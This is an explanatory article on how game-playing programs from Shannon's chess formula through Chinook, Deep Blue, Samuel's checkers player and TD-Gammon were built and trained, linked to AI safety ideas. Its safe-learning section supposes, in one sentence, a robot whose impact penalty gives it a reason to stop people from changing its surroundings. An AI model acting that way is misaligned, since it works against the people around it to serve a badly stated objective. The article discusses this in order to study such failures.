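# Game-playing AI from Chinook to AlphaStar: how the systems were trained and what that implies for safe learning

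## What is a game-playing program, and what does it mean for one to learn?

A game-playing program is a computer program that chooses moves in a game, usually against an opponent. Researchers have written such programs since the early 1950s, first for board games such as checkers, chess, backgammon and Go, and later for video games such as Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Programs now play all four of those board games at least as well as the best people. Some reached that level by examining huge numbers of possible sequences of moves, some by learning from games against themselves, and some of the best known by doing both.

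Much of the framework goes back to Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) conceded that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance, but he hoped that solving it would help with problems that were, such as routing telephone calls or translating between languages. Chess appealed to him partly because its rules sharply define the permitted moves and the goal. Backgammon attracted researchers for similar reasons, according to *Temporal difference learning and TD-Gammon*, because performance is easy to measure and a computer can easily simulate the board, the rules and the outcome. Many tasks outside games are neither easy to simulate nor easy to measure performance on, which matters a good deal for safety.

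### Positions, trees and minimax

A position is meant to record everything about the game so far that affects what can happen next. In chess, this includes the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects the right to castle), what the last move was (which affects one special pawn capture), and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move, because fifty moves without either allow a draw.

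A game tree represents the current position and every position that could follow it as points, with a line for each legal move. A program that could follow every line to the end of the game could label the final positions as won, drawn or lost and work backwards to choose a move, without having to judge the positions in between. Shannon estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves a side gives about 10¹²⁰ variations. A machine checking one variation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

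So the program has to stop early and estimate. The rule it uses is an evaluation function, which gives a position a number saying how good it is for one side. The one that Shannon offered as an illustration works out a total for each side and subtracts Black's total from White's. A side's total is

200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5(D + S + I) + 0.1M.

The first five letters stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops and knights, and P stands for pawns. D, S and I are the numbers of doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are all weaknesses, and M is the number of legal moves available. If White is a knight ahead but has two isolated pawns to Black's none, and everything else is equal, the score is 3 − 1 = +2. The king is worth 200, more than everything else on the board put together, so no other gain can make up for losing it.

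Minimax is the procedure that turns such numbers into a move. Shannon worked through a small case in which White has three legal moves and Black has three replies to each. That makes nine positions at the far edge of the tree, and the program evaluates all nine. Then it works backwards. Black wants the number to be low, so after each White move the program assumes the reply with the lowest score. In the example those lowest scores are +1, −7 and −6. White wants the number to be high, so White plays the move worth +1. As a formula, White picks the move *i* that maximises

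min over *j* of f(Pᵢⱼ),

where Pᵢⱼ is the position after White's move *i* and Black's reply *j*. Deeper searches alternate maximum and minimum in the same way for as many levels as time allows.

Suppose that one of Black's replies to the second move would have left White a queen ahead, at +9. The move is still worth −7, because minimax assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Arthur Samuel, 1959) pointed out that a program that simply headed for the highest number in the tree would need its opponent's cooperation to get there. But assuming the best reply also has a drawback, because a minimax player avoids a position from which it could lose even if its actual opponent would blunder there every time.

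The estimate can also mislead if the program makes it in the middle of an exchange. Just after White's queen captures Black's, the formula puts White nine points ahead, even though Black is about to recapture. Shannon therefore wanted programs to follow exchanges through to a quiet position before evaluating it.

### Reward, return, policy and value

Nothing described so far involves learning. Shannon took his 9, 5 and 3 from ordinary chess teaching and called the 0.5 and 0.1 his own rough estimates. A program built on these numbers would judge positions the same way in its thousandth game as in its first. A program learns when experience changes what it does, and in most of the systems discussed here, experience does this by changing the numbers in the program.

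Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that acts) finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Reward is a number that arrives after each action, under a rule that the designers choose. For chess the natural rule is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. A game may last a hundred moves and give the agent a single informative number, so the agent needs some way of caring about rewards that are far off. That is the job of the return, the total reward from a given time onwards:

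Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time *t*, and γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives a hundred steps later keeps about 37% of its weight if γ is 0.99 but only about 0.003% if γ is 0.9, so an agent trained with the lower value would have almost no reason to prepare for it. In a board game that is sure to end, designers can set γ to 1, and the return is then the result of the game.

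A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, often a neural network that takes in the position and outputs a probability for each move. A value function is a learned estimate of the return still to come from a position if the agent keeps following its policy. With the chess rewards above and no discounting, if an agent wins 60% of its games from some position, draws 10% and loses 30%, the true value of that position under its policy is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

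A value function can serve as the evaluation function in a search, and the two terms are easy to confuse, but their numbers mean different things. Shannon's +2 is a rule of thumb that no single game could show to be wrong. A learned value predicts results, so the program can play on, compare the prediction with what happens, and correct it. Temporal-difference learning can correct a prediction before the game ends, by moving it towards the one made a step later.

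The values also depend on the policy and on the opponent. A position that is excellent against the opponents met in training may be poor against different ones. The agent also has to explore, which means sometimes playing moves that look worse and may well be worse. If it always played the move it currently rates highest, it would never find out how good the others are.

### Where the skill comes from

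People can write the knowledge down. Shannon's formula is a small example, and later chess machines used the same approach with far more terms.

A program can also learn by copying people. In imitation learning, designers train a policy to predict the moves people made in recorded games. This needs no reward and quickly produces a sensible style of play, but copying alone is unlikely to produce moves that people don't play. The Go program AlphaGo began this way. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that attempts to write good evaluation rules for Go by hand had failed. The knowledge therefore had to come from databases of games at first and, in the later AlphaGo Zero, from self-play.

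Self-play is training in which the agent plays against itself or its own earlier versions. It supplies as many games as the computer has time for, against an opponent that improves at the same rate as the learner. The backgammon program TD-Gammon started from random weights and learned only from games against itself. *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* reports that the program reached a strong intermediate level with only a raw description of the board as input. It reached the strong master level that made it famous after Tesauro added hand-crafted features to the input. Most of the celebrated systems also combine sources of skill in this way, so the table below gives the main source for each. The years are those of the results in the last column.

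| Year | System | Game | Main source of skill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Samuel's checkers player | Checkers | Features written by a person; learning from play, including against itself | Learned to play better than its author, but not at master level |
| 1994 | TD-Gammon | Backgammon | Self-play, with some hand-crafted features | Estimated at strong master level |
| 1994 | Chinook | Checkers | Hand-written knowledge, deep search and endgame databases | Took the man-machine world title |
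| 1997 | Deep Blue | Chess | Hand-written knowledge and very fast search | Beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 |
| 2015 | Atari agents (DQN) | 49 Atari video games | Reinforcement learning from the screen and the score | Reached at least 75% of a human tester's score in more than half the games |
| 2016 | AlphaGo | Go | Imitation of human games, then self-play, with search | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players, 4–1 |
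| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | Go | Self-play, with search | Beat the version that had defeated Lee 100–0 |
| 2017 | AlphaZero | Chess, shogi and Go | Self-play, with search | Beat leading programs in all three games |
| 2019 | OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | Self-play, with extra rewards designed by people | Beat the reigning world champion team 2–0 |
| 2019 | AlphaStar | StarCraft II | Imitation of human games, then self-play against a population of agents | Ranked above 99.8% of active human players |
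| 2019 | MuZero | Chess, shogi, Go and Atari games | Reinforcement learning with a learned model of the game, plus search | At least matched AlphaZero without a built-in simulator of the rules |

Two of these systems, Chinook and Deep Blue, did not become champions by trial and error, so they tell us little about what trial and error produces. They often appear in lists of reinforcement learning milestones, but they don't belong there. Deep Blue's chips recognised about 8,000 patterns on the board, each with its own value, and people made or tuned the large majority of the features and weights by hand. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) mention only two cases in which automated tools helped. Chinook combined search and an opening library with human checkers knowledge and a database of exact results for positions with few pieces left. The calculation that Shannon's paper showed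 to be impossible for a whole game of chess is possible for these positions, and the database stores its results.

Readers could misread Samuel's row in the other direction. With 8 or 10 hours of machine time, his program could learn to play checkers better than he did. But after years of further work, Samuel wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that it still could not outplay checkers masters.

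Search is separate from the three sources, and a program can combine it with any of them. A program with better judgement also needs less search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the conventional program it beat, examined about 70 million. AlphaZero chose its positions with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that mostly explores moves that look promising so far.

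### What "safe learning" means

Three months after AlphaGo beat Lee, researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of things that can go wrong when machines learn. The paper focuses on accidents, meaning cases where designers have an objective in mind, perhaps only loosely stated, and the system they build for it produces harmful and unexpected results. Its running example is a fictional robot that cleans an office.

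"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the process went wrong. The designers may write down the wrong objective. They may know the right one but find it impractical to check often, as when a cleaning robot would have to ask people whether each stray object belongs to anybody. Or the objective may be right but the learning process may cause harm, either because exploration does damage or because the robot moves from an office to a factory floor, where the behavior it learned is dangerous.

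The list was a research agenda, and later work has questioned how complete it is. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of its problems with real cases and finds aspects that the framework misses. The review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) lists eight types of risk, including unsafe exploration and misspecified systems, but also adversarial attacks and a lack of monitoring. For programs that learn games, though, the 2016 division is a good place to start, with small changes. Safe learning then depends on whether the objective is right, whether behaviour holds up in new situations, and whether training itself does harm. Objectives that are impractical to check belong under the first question, because an agent trained on a poor stand-in has the wrong objective in practice. Amodei and colleagues grouped exploration with new situations, but they are separate here because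 exploration concerns damage during training, while new situations mostly arise afterwards.

The rules of a game define who wins, but someone still has to put that objective into the program. Samuel's checkers player scored positions partly by its advantage in pieces, and Samuel noted that reversing the sign of that one term would make the program play "give-away" checkers. Learning would then make it better at giving its pieces away.

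Outside a game, an objective can also leave out things that matter. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. Its designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they can't list every object that might be in the way. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising any change to the surroundings instead, and found that the obvious versions fail. A robot penalised for any difference from the starting state has a reason to stop people from changing things too. It is better to compare the robot's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box. A chess program avoids these problems because its reward and its actions concern only the board.

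Concerns about how a program behaves in new situations are harder to dismiss, even for games. The rules of Go stay the same after training, but the opponents change, and a program that learned by playing itself has practised mainly against play like its own.

Games differ most from the rest of the world in how little harm training does. The last version of TD-Gammon trained on nearly 1.5 million games against itself, and its losses harmed nobody. The cleaning robot also has to experiment, for instance with different ways of mopping, but it might try putting the wet mop into an electrical socket.

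## How did Chinook and Deep Blue beat champions with hand-built knowledge?

Chinook and Deep Blue both chose their moves by minimax with a hand-written evaluation function, as Shannon had proposed in 1950. By the 1990s, programs could search far more of the game tree, and their programmers had put far more knowledge into the evaluation function.

### How a program can skip most of the tree

Plain minimax evaluates every position at the edge of the tree. Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer while leaving many of them out. Take a tree of the same shape as Shannon's small example, with scores made up for the purpose:

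| White's move | Black's first reply | Second reply | Third reply | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +9 | +3 | −7 |
| C | +5 | −6 | +2 | −6 |

The program starts with move A, evaluates all three replies and finds that White can count on +1. Then it turns to B. The first reply scores −7, and because Black can choose that reply, B is worth −7 at most. B therefore can't beat A, so the program drops it without evaluating the other two replies. C's first reply scores +5, which means C could still beat A, but the second scores −6, so the program drops C without evaluating the third. It has evaluated six positions instead of nine, and it plays the same move minimax would have chosen.

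In deeper trees, the program tracks two numbers as it searches. Alpha is the score White can already guarantee, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to. When alpha reaches beta in a branch, the program stops searching it because one of the players would never let the game go there.

The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it had taken B first, then C, then A, it would have had to evaluate all nine positions. A search *d* levels deep with *b* moves in each position has roughly bᵈ positions, but in the best case alpha-beta needs only about b^(d/2) of them, according to *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007). With Shannon's 30 moves and a depth of eight, this reduces 656 billion positions to about a million. The same computer can therefore look about twice as far ahead if it tries good moves early. Programs usually search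 one level deep, then two, then three, and start each round with the best move from the last one. They also save work by storing the values of positions. In the 1960s, the MIT program Mac Hack Six already kept a table of values for positions it had reached more than once, according to *Computer Chess and Search*.

Pruning doesn't cure the horizon effect, the main weakness of a search that stops at a fixed depth. Suppose a program searches six levels ahead and finds that it loses a bishop, worth 3, at the sixth. It also finds that it could give up a pawn, worth 1, in a way that forces the opponent to respond. The pawn sacrifice takes up two levels, so the loss of the bishop moves to the eighth, beyond the search's reach. This line scores −1 instead of −3, so the program gives up the pawn. A move later the bishop is still trapped, and the program ends up 4 points down.

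Shannon's rule of evaluating only quiet positions helps with exchanges, but a slow threat like this one can exist in a position that looks quiet. The usual remedy is to search forcing or dangerous lines more deeply, which moves the horizon further away on those lines but does not remove it.

### Chinook

Jonathan Schaeffer and others at the University of Alberta began work on Chinook in 1989 to challenge the world checkers champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley had lost three games between 1950 and 1991.

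Chinook's evaluation function added up weighted features, much as Shannon's did, and its developers set the weights by hand. In a later experiment, the program learned them from play. On 1994 hardware, Chinook searched at least 19 plies deep on average (a ply is one move by one player) and extended some lines to 45.

Chinook differed from chess programs most in the size of its endgame databases. The team built these backwards, starting with the 120 positions that have a single piece on the board, which are trivial wins for the side with the piece. Then they worked through the 6,972 positions with two pieces. Play from each of these leads either to a one-piece position, whose result is already known, or to a repetition, which is a draw. Positions with three pieces lead back to the first two groups, and so on. In 1989 the databases stopped at four pieces. For the 1994 match, Chinook had part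 of the eight-piece set, which has about 406 billion positions in total.

Because the results in the databases are exact, Chinook could not miss a trap that lay beyond a database position. Checkers suits this method because players must capture when they can, and pieces disappear quickly. Even on the first move of the game, some lines of Chinook's search reached the databases.

In 1990 Chinook earned the right to play Tinsley for the world championship. The checkers federations refused to sanction the match, and the organisers created a separate man-machine title for it. IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved* (2007) records that the first match took place in London in 1992. Tinsley won it by four games to two, with the rest drawn. The first six games of the 1994 rematch were draws. Tinsley then resigned the match and the title because of his health. Doctors diagnosed cancer the following week,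 and he died eight months later.

Chinook took the title without ever having won a match against Tinsley. It defended the title twice and lost no more games. When the team retired it in 1997, its rating was about 200 points higher than the best human player's, so it could be expected to take three quarters of the points against that player. This is good evidence that Chinook was by then the strongest player in the world, but we can't infer from it whether Chinook would have beaten Tinsley in 1994.

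### What "solved" guarantees

Schaeffer's team kept working after the matches, partly because a program that played perfectly would settle the question in a way no match result could. In 2007 they announced a proof that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

The proof combined search from both ends of the game. The databases now covered all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. Another program tracked which positions near the start still needed a result and passed them to two search programs, one of them Chinook. The team could skip most of the game for the same reason alpha-beta can. One White reply that holds the draw is enough to show that Black can't force a win with a given opening move. The proof needed only 19 three-move openings.

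Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and the program examined less than one in a million of them, even counting those in the databases. Schaeffer and colleagues put the forward search at roughly 10¹⁴ positions. The magazine Science News wrongly reported that the program had examined every position.

Researchers distinguish three levels of solving a game. A game is ultra-weakly solved if the result of perfect play is known but not how to achieve it, weakly solved if there is also a strategy that achieves it from the starting position, and strongly solved if the result is known for every position that can arise. Checkers is weakly solved, so the program is guaranteed never to lose from the starting position, whichever side it plays.

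No amount of winning gives that guarantee. Tinsley still lost occasionally, despite an almost perfect record over four decades. A program's record also covers only the opponents it has met, and the next one may play in a way that none of them did, whereas the proof assumes nothing about the opponent.

The proof only covers how to draw, so if the opponent makes a losing mistake, the stored strategy may not show how to exploit it. It also gives no guarantee for an arbitrary position in the middle of the game, unless the proof or the databases cover that position. Trusting the proof also means trusting the programs that produced it, which ran on many machines for years. The team checked the results for consistency, had parts of them independently verified, and compared the main lines with published human analysis, finding errors only in the human analysis. These checks make an error unlikely,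 but mathematicians usually want more certainty than that.

### Deep Blue

Chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, and nobody has solved it. Deep Blue had endgame databases too, but it had to estimate the value of nearly every position it reached.

Deep Blue grew out of Feng-hsiung Hsu's work as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, which he and Murray Campbell continued at IBM. The initial goal was speed. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls wanting to see what would happen if a machine of the class of Belle, a champion chess computer of the early 1980s, were made a thousand times faster. The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chess chips that Hsu had designed. The processors searched the upper part of the tree and passed positions to the chips, which searched the last few levels and evaluated the positions there. Campbell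 and colleagues report an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the 1997 match. The more famous figure of 200 million appears as an average on design slides in the archive of Hot Chips, a processor conference.

Speed wasn't enough for Deep Blue to win its first match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in Philadelphia in February 1996. Deep Blue won the opening game, the first time a machine had beaten a reigning champion under normal tournament conditions. Kasparov then won three of the remaining five games and drew two, to win the match 4–2. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu*, Hsu says the team learned from the match that the computer lacked chess knowledge. They brought in grandmasters to supply it, and Hsu revised the chip. The evaluation function grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000, and according to Campbell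 and colleagues, some of the new ones were added to fix specific problems from the 1996 games.

Two automated tools helped with Deep Blue's weights. One varied the weights of selected features step by step to see whether they settled on a stable value. When they didn't, the team took this as a sign that the feature was too crude and looked at it again. The other tool came from Gerald Tesauro, the author of TD-Gammon, who used a training method from his backgammon work to tune the weights for the pawns that shelter the king.

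One of the chip's tables, which dealt with rooks on files, shows what the hand-built knowledge was like. A rook moves along files, the columns of the board, so it can do more on a file with no pawns in the way than behind a pawn of its own. Chess books teach this, but to put it into an evaluation function, someone has to write down a number for each case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rook gets 0.1 behind its own pawn, 0.3 if only an enemy pawn stands on the file and 0.5 if the file is empty. A grandmaster could object that the middle number is too low. The programmer could change it to 0.4, and every position with one such rook would then score 0.1 higher, with everything else unchanged.

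Strong players also know that a closed file may open later, and that it can help to put the rooks there first. Deep Blue did this in the second game of the 1997 match. By move 25 it had two rooks behind its own pawn on the a-file, and it opened the file with a pawn exchange only at move 36. A poster in the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* says that Hsu's memoir *Behind Deep Blue* discusses the handling of potentially open files among the debated changes to the program at about that time.

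Such repairs were limited because the team could change the values in the tables but not the patterns that the chip recognised, which were part of its circuits. The slides mention connections for extra hardware to deal with any new weaknesses, but the team never used them.

### Were the hand-built machines predictable?

People wrote or approved nearly everything in Deep Blue, but they mostly didn't know which individual moves it would make.

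Three weeks after the 1996 match, John Horgan, in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, asked the team whether the computer always made the same move in the same position. Hsu said it might behave differently even with the same program and hardware, because the search ran in parallel. When many chips work at once, small differences in timing can change which results are available when the program decides what to search next. When asked to explain some of the moves from the first game, Campbell said this was hard to do for a search of about 20 billion moves.

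The rooks-on-files table shows where the difficulty comes from. It is easy to see how changing 0.3 to 0.4 affects the score of one position. Whether it changes the machine's move depends on how the new number carries back through billions of positions, and the only practical way to find out is to run the search. Someone who could foresee every move of Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue, but Joseph Hoane, one of its programmers, told Horgan that any cheap commercial chess program could beat him.

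In the final game of the 1997 match, Kasparov used what he knew about computers in general to predict Deep Blue's play, and he got it wrong. He made a pawn move that allowed White to sacrifice a knight. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* quotes him as reasoning that machines don't give up a piece without seeing a concrete return, so he expected the knight to retreat. Deep Blue sacrificed it at once, and Kasparov concluded that somebody had put the move into its opening library. His rule about computers may have been right for Deep Blue's search, but the opening library overrode the search. He resigned after 19 moves and lost the match.

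Deep Blue also had ordinary programming errors. Near the end of the first game of that match, which Kasparov was winning, it made a rook move that lost immediately. In the radio story *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014), Campbell says the machine had been about to play a move that prolonged the game, but switched at the last second and "due to a bug in the program" played a random move instead. Hsu had said much the same in his memoir. The forum thread quotes him as writing that the same bug had made a smaller version of the machine throw away a pawn in a training match, that it was related to how the program managed its time, and that Hoane fixed it on the night after game 1.

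Two members of the team reported the fault, one of them about ten years before Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* made the story popular. Neither had an obvious reason to invent a fault in his own machine. Hyatt first called the story nonsense, but withdrew that when another poster produced the passages from Hsu.

The evidence is poor for the popular version's further claim that Kasparov took the random move for deep calculation, was frightened by it, and lost the match as a result. Campbell presents this as his theory. Mig Greengard, Kasparov's aide, told Foo that he had asked Kasparov about it, and that Kasparov called it ridiculous and said the move had no effect on him.

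### Game 2 and what the logs could settle

Greengard traces Kasparov's trouble to the second game instead. Kasparov had set a trap that computers usually fell for, and Deep Blue avoided it with a very strong quiet move. Later it allowed a possible draw, but Kasparov assumed that the machine wouldn't have allowed one, so he didn't look for it and resigned. He learned of the possible draw afterwards. He didn't think a computer would play so well and then so carelessly in the same game, and he accused IBM of cheating. IBM denied that anyone had intervened during play. It had refused to give him the machine's logs, but later published them.

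The log for move 37 survives in Hyatt's posts and bears directly on the accusation. Kasparov had expected Deep Blue to move its queen to b6, where he thought it would win a pawn. That move had the highest score in the ninth and tenth rounds of deepening, at 53 and then 55 (apparently in hundredths of a pawn). In the eleventh round its score fell to 32, and Deep Blue instead played a bishop move to e4, which scored 37. This is an example of the horizon effect in a real game, since one more round of search exposed a problem with the queen move that ten rounds had missed.

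A log that the accused party publishes afterward proves little by itself. But Hyatt also gave the position to Crafty, his own chess program, and it too started with the queen move, rated it lower after searching deeper, and settled on the bishop move. So the move needed no human help. This is fairly strong evidence about move 37, but the other moves of the game would need the same check. Hyatt was not fully independent, since Hsu had asked him to proofread the memoir, but anyone with a chess program can repeat the test.

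An outsider with the right documents could have read Deep Blue's objective, features, weights and opening library, and the team could change a number in a table and know exactly what they had changed. The search was harder to inspect because the machine printed only a score and its principal line, the sequence of moves it calculated as best for both sides. Finding out why the queen move lost 23 points between the tenth and eleventh rounds requires searching the position again.

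## How did programs first learn from their own games?

Deep Blue's team set most of its weights by hand, but by then programs had been adjusting their own weights for about forty years. The best known early example was Arthur Samuel's checkers player. Its method had a serious weakness because it hardly used the results of the games.

### Samuel's checkers player

Like Chinook and Deep Blue after it, Samuel's program used minimax with a weighted sum of features. In rote learning, the simplest kind he tried, the program stored each position it met together with the score from its search. When a stored position turned up at the edge of a later search, the program used the stored score. That score came from looking several moves ahead, so the new search effectively went deeper.

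Rote learning only helps with positions that come up again. To judge other positions better, the program had to change the weights in its evaluation function, which it did by comparing two estimates of the same position. Suppose the function scores a position at +2, but a search finds that the best line leads to a position worth +5. The second score is probably more accurate because the search looks further ahead. The program therefore raises the function's score for the original position by giving slightly more weight to the features that favoured the program there and less to those that counted against it.

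Samuel also had the program play against a copy of itself. One copy, Alpha, changed its weights after every move, while the other, Beta, kept the same weights for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often (usually three times), the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. So the program used game results to choose which weights to keep, but not to make the changes after each move.

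Those changes stop when the direct scores agree with the searched ones. An evaluation function can easily meet this condition by scoring every position zero, since every search then returns zero as well, but such a function is useless for choosing a move.

Samuel knew this, so as a safeguard he gave piece advantage a large weight that the learning could not change. The player with more pieces usually wins at checkers, so this tied the scores to winning. But Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto point out in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* that the safeguard only makes useless solutions less likely, because the other weights could still shift until they cancelled the fixed one. For example, if the side with more pieces usually has more moves available, a negative weight on available moves would undo part of the credit for the pieces.

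Samuel saw his program get worse during long stretches of self-play, and he got it improving again by setting its largest weight to zero. He thought this moved the program away from weights that no small change could improve. Sutton and Barto suggest that it may instead have moved the program away from an evaluation that was consistent but had little to do with winning.

The 1967 version added alpha-beta pruning, replaced the weighted sum with tables that scored combinations of features, and learned largely from the recorded moves of strong players. By then the program's reputation exceeded its strength. In the early 1960s, after an earlier version won a single game against Robert Nealy, a strong player, many researchers decided checkers was no longer interesting and switched to chess. Nealy beat the program in a match a year later without losing a game, according to *Solving the Game of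 Checkers*.

### How TD(λ) uses the result

In 1988 Sutton published a general form of temporal-difference learning, called TD(λ), that ties the predictions to the actual result. In *Temporal difference learning and TD-Gammon*, the change in the weights after each move is

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ₌₁ᵗ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ.

Here w stands for the weights and Yₜ for the predicted result at time *t*. The bracket is the difference between one prediction and the next. The learning rate α is a small number that keeps any single game from changing the weights too much. The gradient ∇Yₖ measures how the prediction for position *k* changes with each weight, which determines which weights to change and in which direction. The factor λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, controls how far back a correction reaches. For a position three moves earlier, the correction is multiplied by λ³. At the end of the game, the actual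 result replaces Yₜ₊₁.

Take a short game with three positions, which the program values at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, followed by a win worth 1. The differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose that the program keeps its values in a lookup table with a separate entry for each position, so that correcting one entry leaves the others alone. With a learning rate of 0.1, the values become:

| Position | Before | λ = 0 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
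|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.532 | 0.55 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.631 | 0.64 |
| Third | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

With λ = 0, each value moves a tenth of the way towards the next one. The first position rises from 0.5 to 0.51 because the program already rated the second position higher, and it would have risen just as much if the game had been lost. The win changes only the third position's value, and it takes more games for the result to affect the values of the earlier positions.

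With λ = 1, each value moves a tenth of the way towards the final result. The result affects the values of early positions sooner, but so do later mistakes. If the program plays well for fifty moves and then blunders and loses, all fifty earlier positions lose value. Values of λ between 0 and 1 are a compromise.

The final step removes the flaw in Samuel's method because the program can no longer settle on the same value for every position. If it values every position at 0.5, the differences between positions are all zero, but the last position still differs from a win by 0.5.

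TD(λ) is not guaranteed to learn good weights. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000), in *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, note that it has been proven to get close to the best possible weights if the evaluation is a weighted sum and the way of choosing moves doesn't depend on the weights being learned. TD-Gammon met neither condition.

### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two players race their checkers along a track in opposite directions, moving by the roll of two dice. If you leave a checker alone on a point, your opponent can land on it and send it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a point stop your opponent from landing there. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so each extra ply of search multiplies the number of positions by about 400, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. This made Deep Blue's approach of searching many moves ahead impractical,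 so a backgammon program had to evaluate positions accurately instead.

Gerald Tesauro's network took in the number of checkers each side had on each point. A middle layer of "hidden units" combined these numbers, and four outputs estimated each side's chances of an ordinary win or a gammon, which counts double. The hidden units let the value of a point depend on the rest of the board, which a plain weighted sum cannot do. For example, holding the 7 point is useful early in the game, when it blocks the opponent, but a liability once all your other checkers are home.

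The network started with random weights and chose the moves for both sides. The first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 when people play. Within a few thousand games, it had learned to hit exposed checkers, avoid leaving its own exposed, and build blocking points. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units played as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

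Neurogammon also had hand-made inputs, such as the strength of a blockade. Tesauro then added these inputs to TD-Gammon, which became far stronger than Neurogammon. So training on self-play worked better than training on expert games, but the human knowledge in the inputs still helped a lot.

TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players in 1991. Version 2.0, which trained for longer and searched two plies deep, lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992. Version 2.1 then lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Robertie estimated that the program was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best players in the world. Forty games are too few to confirm his estimate, because each game is worth at least a point and luck alone can easily move the average by 0.15 points.

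Checking individual moves is a better test. In a rollout, a computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice and averages the results. Kit Woolsey, then one of the ten highest-rated players, used rollouts to check the difficult decisions in dozens of TD-Gammon's games. He concluded that its judgement of positions was far better than his own, though his technique was still better in some simpler positions where a player can calculate.

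TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while good play depends on much smaller differences. The errors mostly cancelled when the program compared moves, because the moves available on one turn lead to similar positions and the network made similar errors about them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two moves are really worth 0.30 and 0.27 and the network values them at 0.42 and 0.39. Both estimates are 0.12 too high, but the program still picks the better move.

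The errors don't cancel in the same way when a player decides whether to offer to double the stakes, because this depends on how good the position is, not on which of two positions is better. Tesauro left doubling out of the training and later added a formula that used the network's estimates. Robertie listed doubling among the program's few weaknesses. In 1998 a later version lost a 100-game match to Malcolm Davis by eight points, probably because of one bad doubling decision.

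TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For thirty years, experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. This risks a hit but gains a strong position if the opponent misses. TD-Gammon rated moving one of the two rearmost checkers forward a single point as the better play. After Robertie published the program's analysis in 1992, a few top players tried the move and won tournaments with it, and by 1995 nearly everyone was playing it. The tournament results matter as evidence because TD-Gammon had played both sides in its rollouts, so errors in its play could have skewed the analysis.

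### Why backgammon was a good choice

Tesauro gave several reasons why self-play had worked so well in backgammon. The dice lead the program into many kinds of position, even if it always plays the move it rates highest. Games also end, even between players who move at random, because checkers only go backwards when hit. In a game where random players can shuffle pieces back and forth forever, the program might never receive a result to learn from. Finally, small changes in a backgammon position usually change the chance of winning only slightly, which suits a neural network, whereas in chess moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a loss.

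The basics were also easy for the network to learn. A weighted sum of the inputs was enough to capture the first things it learned, such as that exposed checkers are bad, and these alone made it better than a typical human beginner. Tesauro doubted that a weighted sum would work nearly as well in chess or Go, where a piece's value depends more on the pieces around it.

He also warned about using self-play in games without dice. A program might explore only a small part of the game and develop "some horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results". Suppose a chess program hasn't learned to attack a king. Neither side attacks in its training games, so an exposed king never leads to a loss, and the program learns that king safety doesn't matter. Its predictions are accurate for games against itself but fail against an opponent who attacks.

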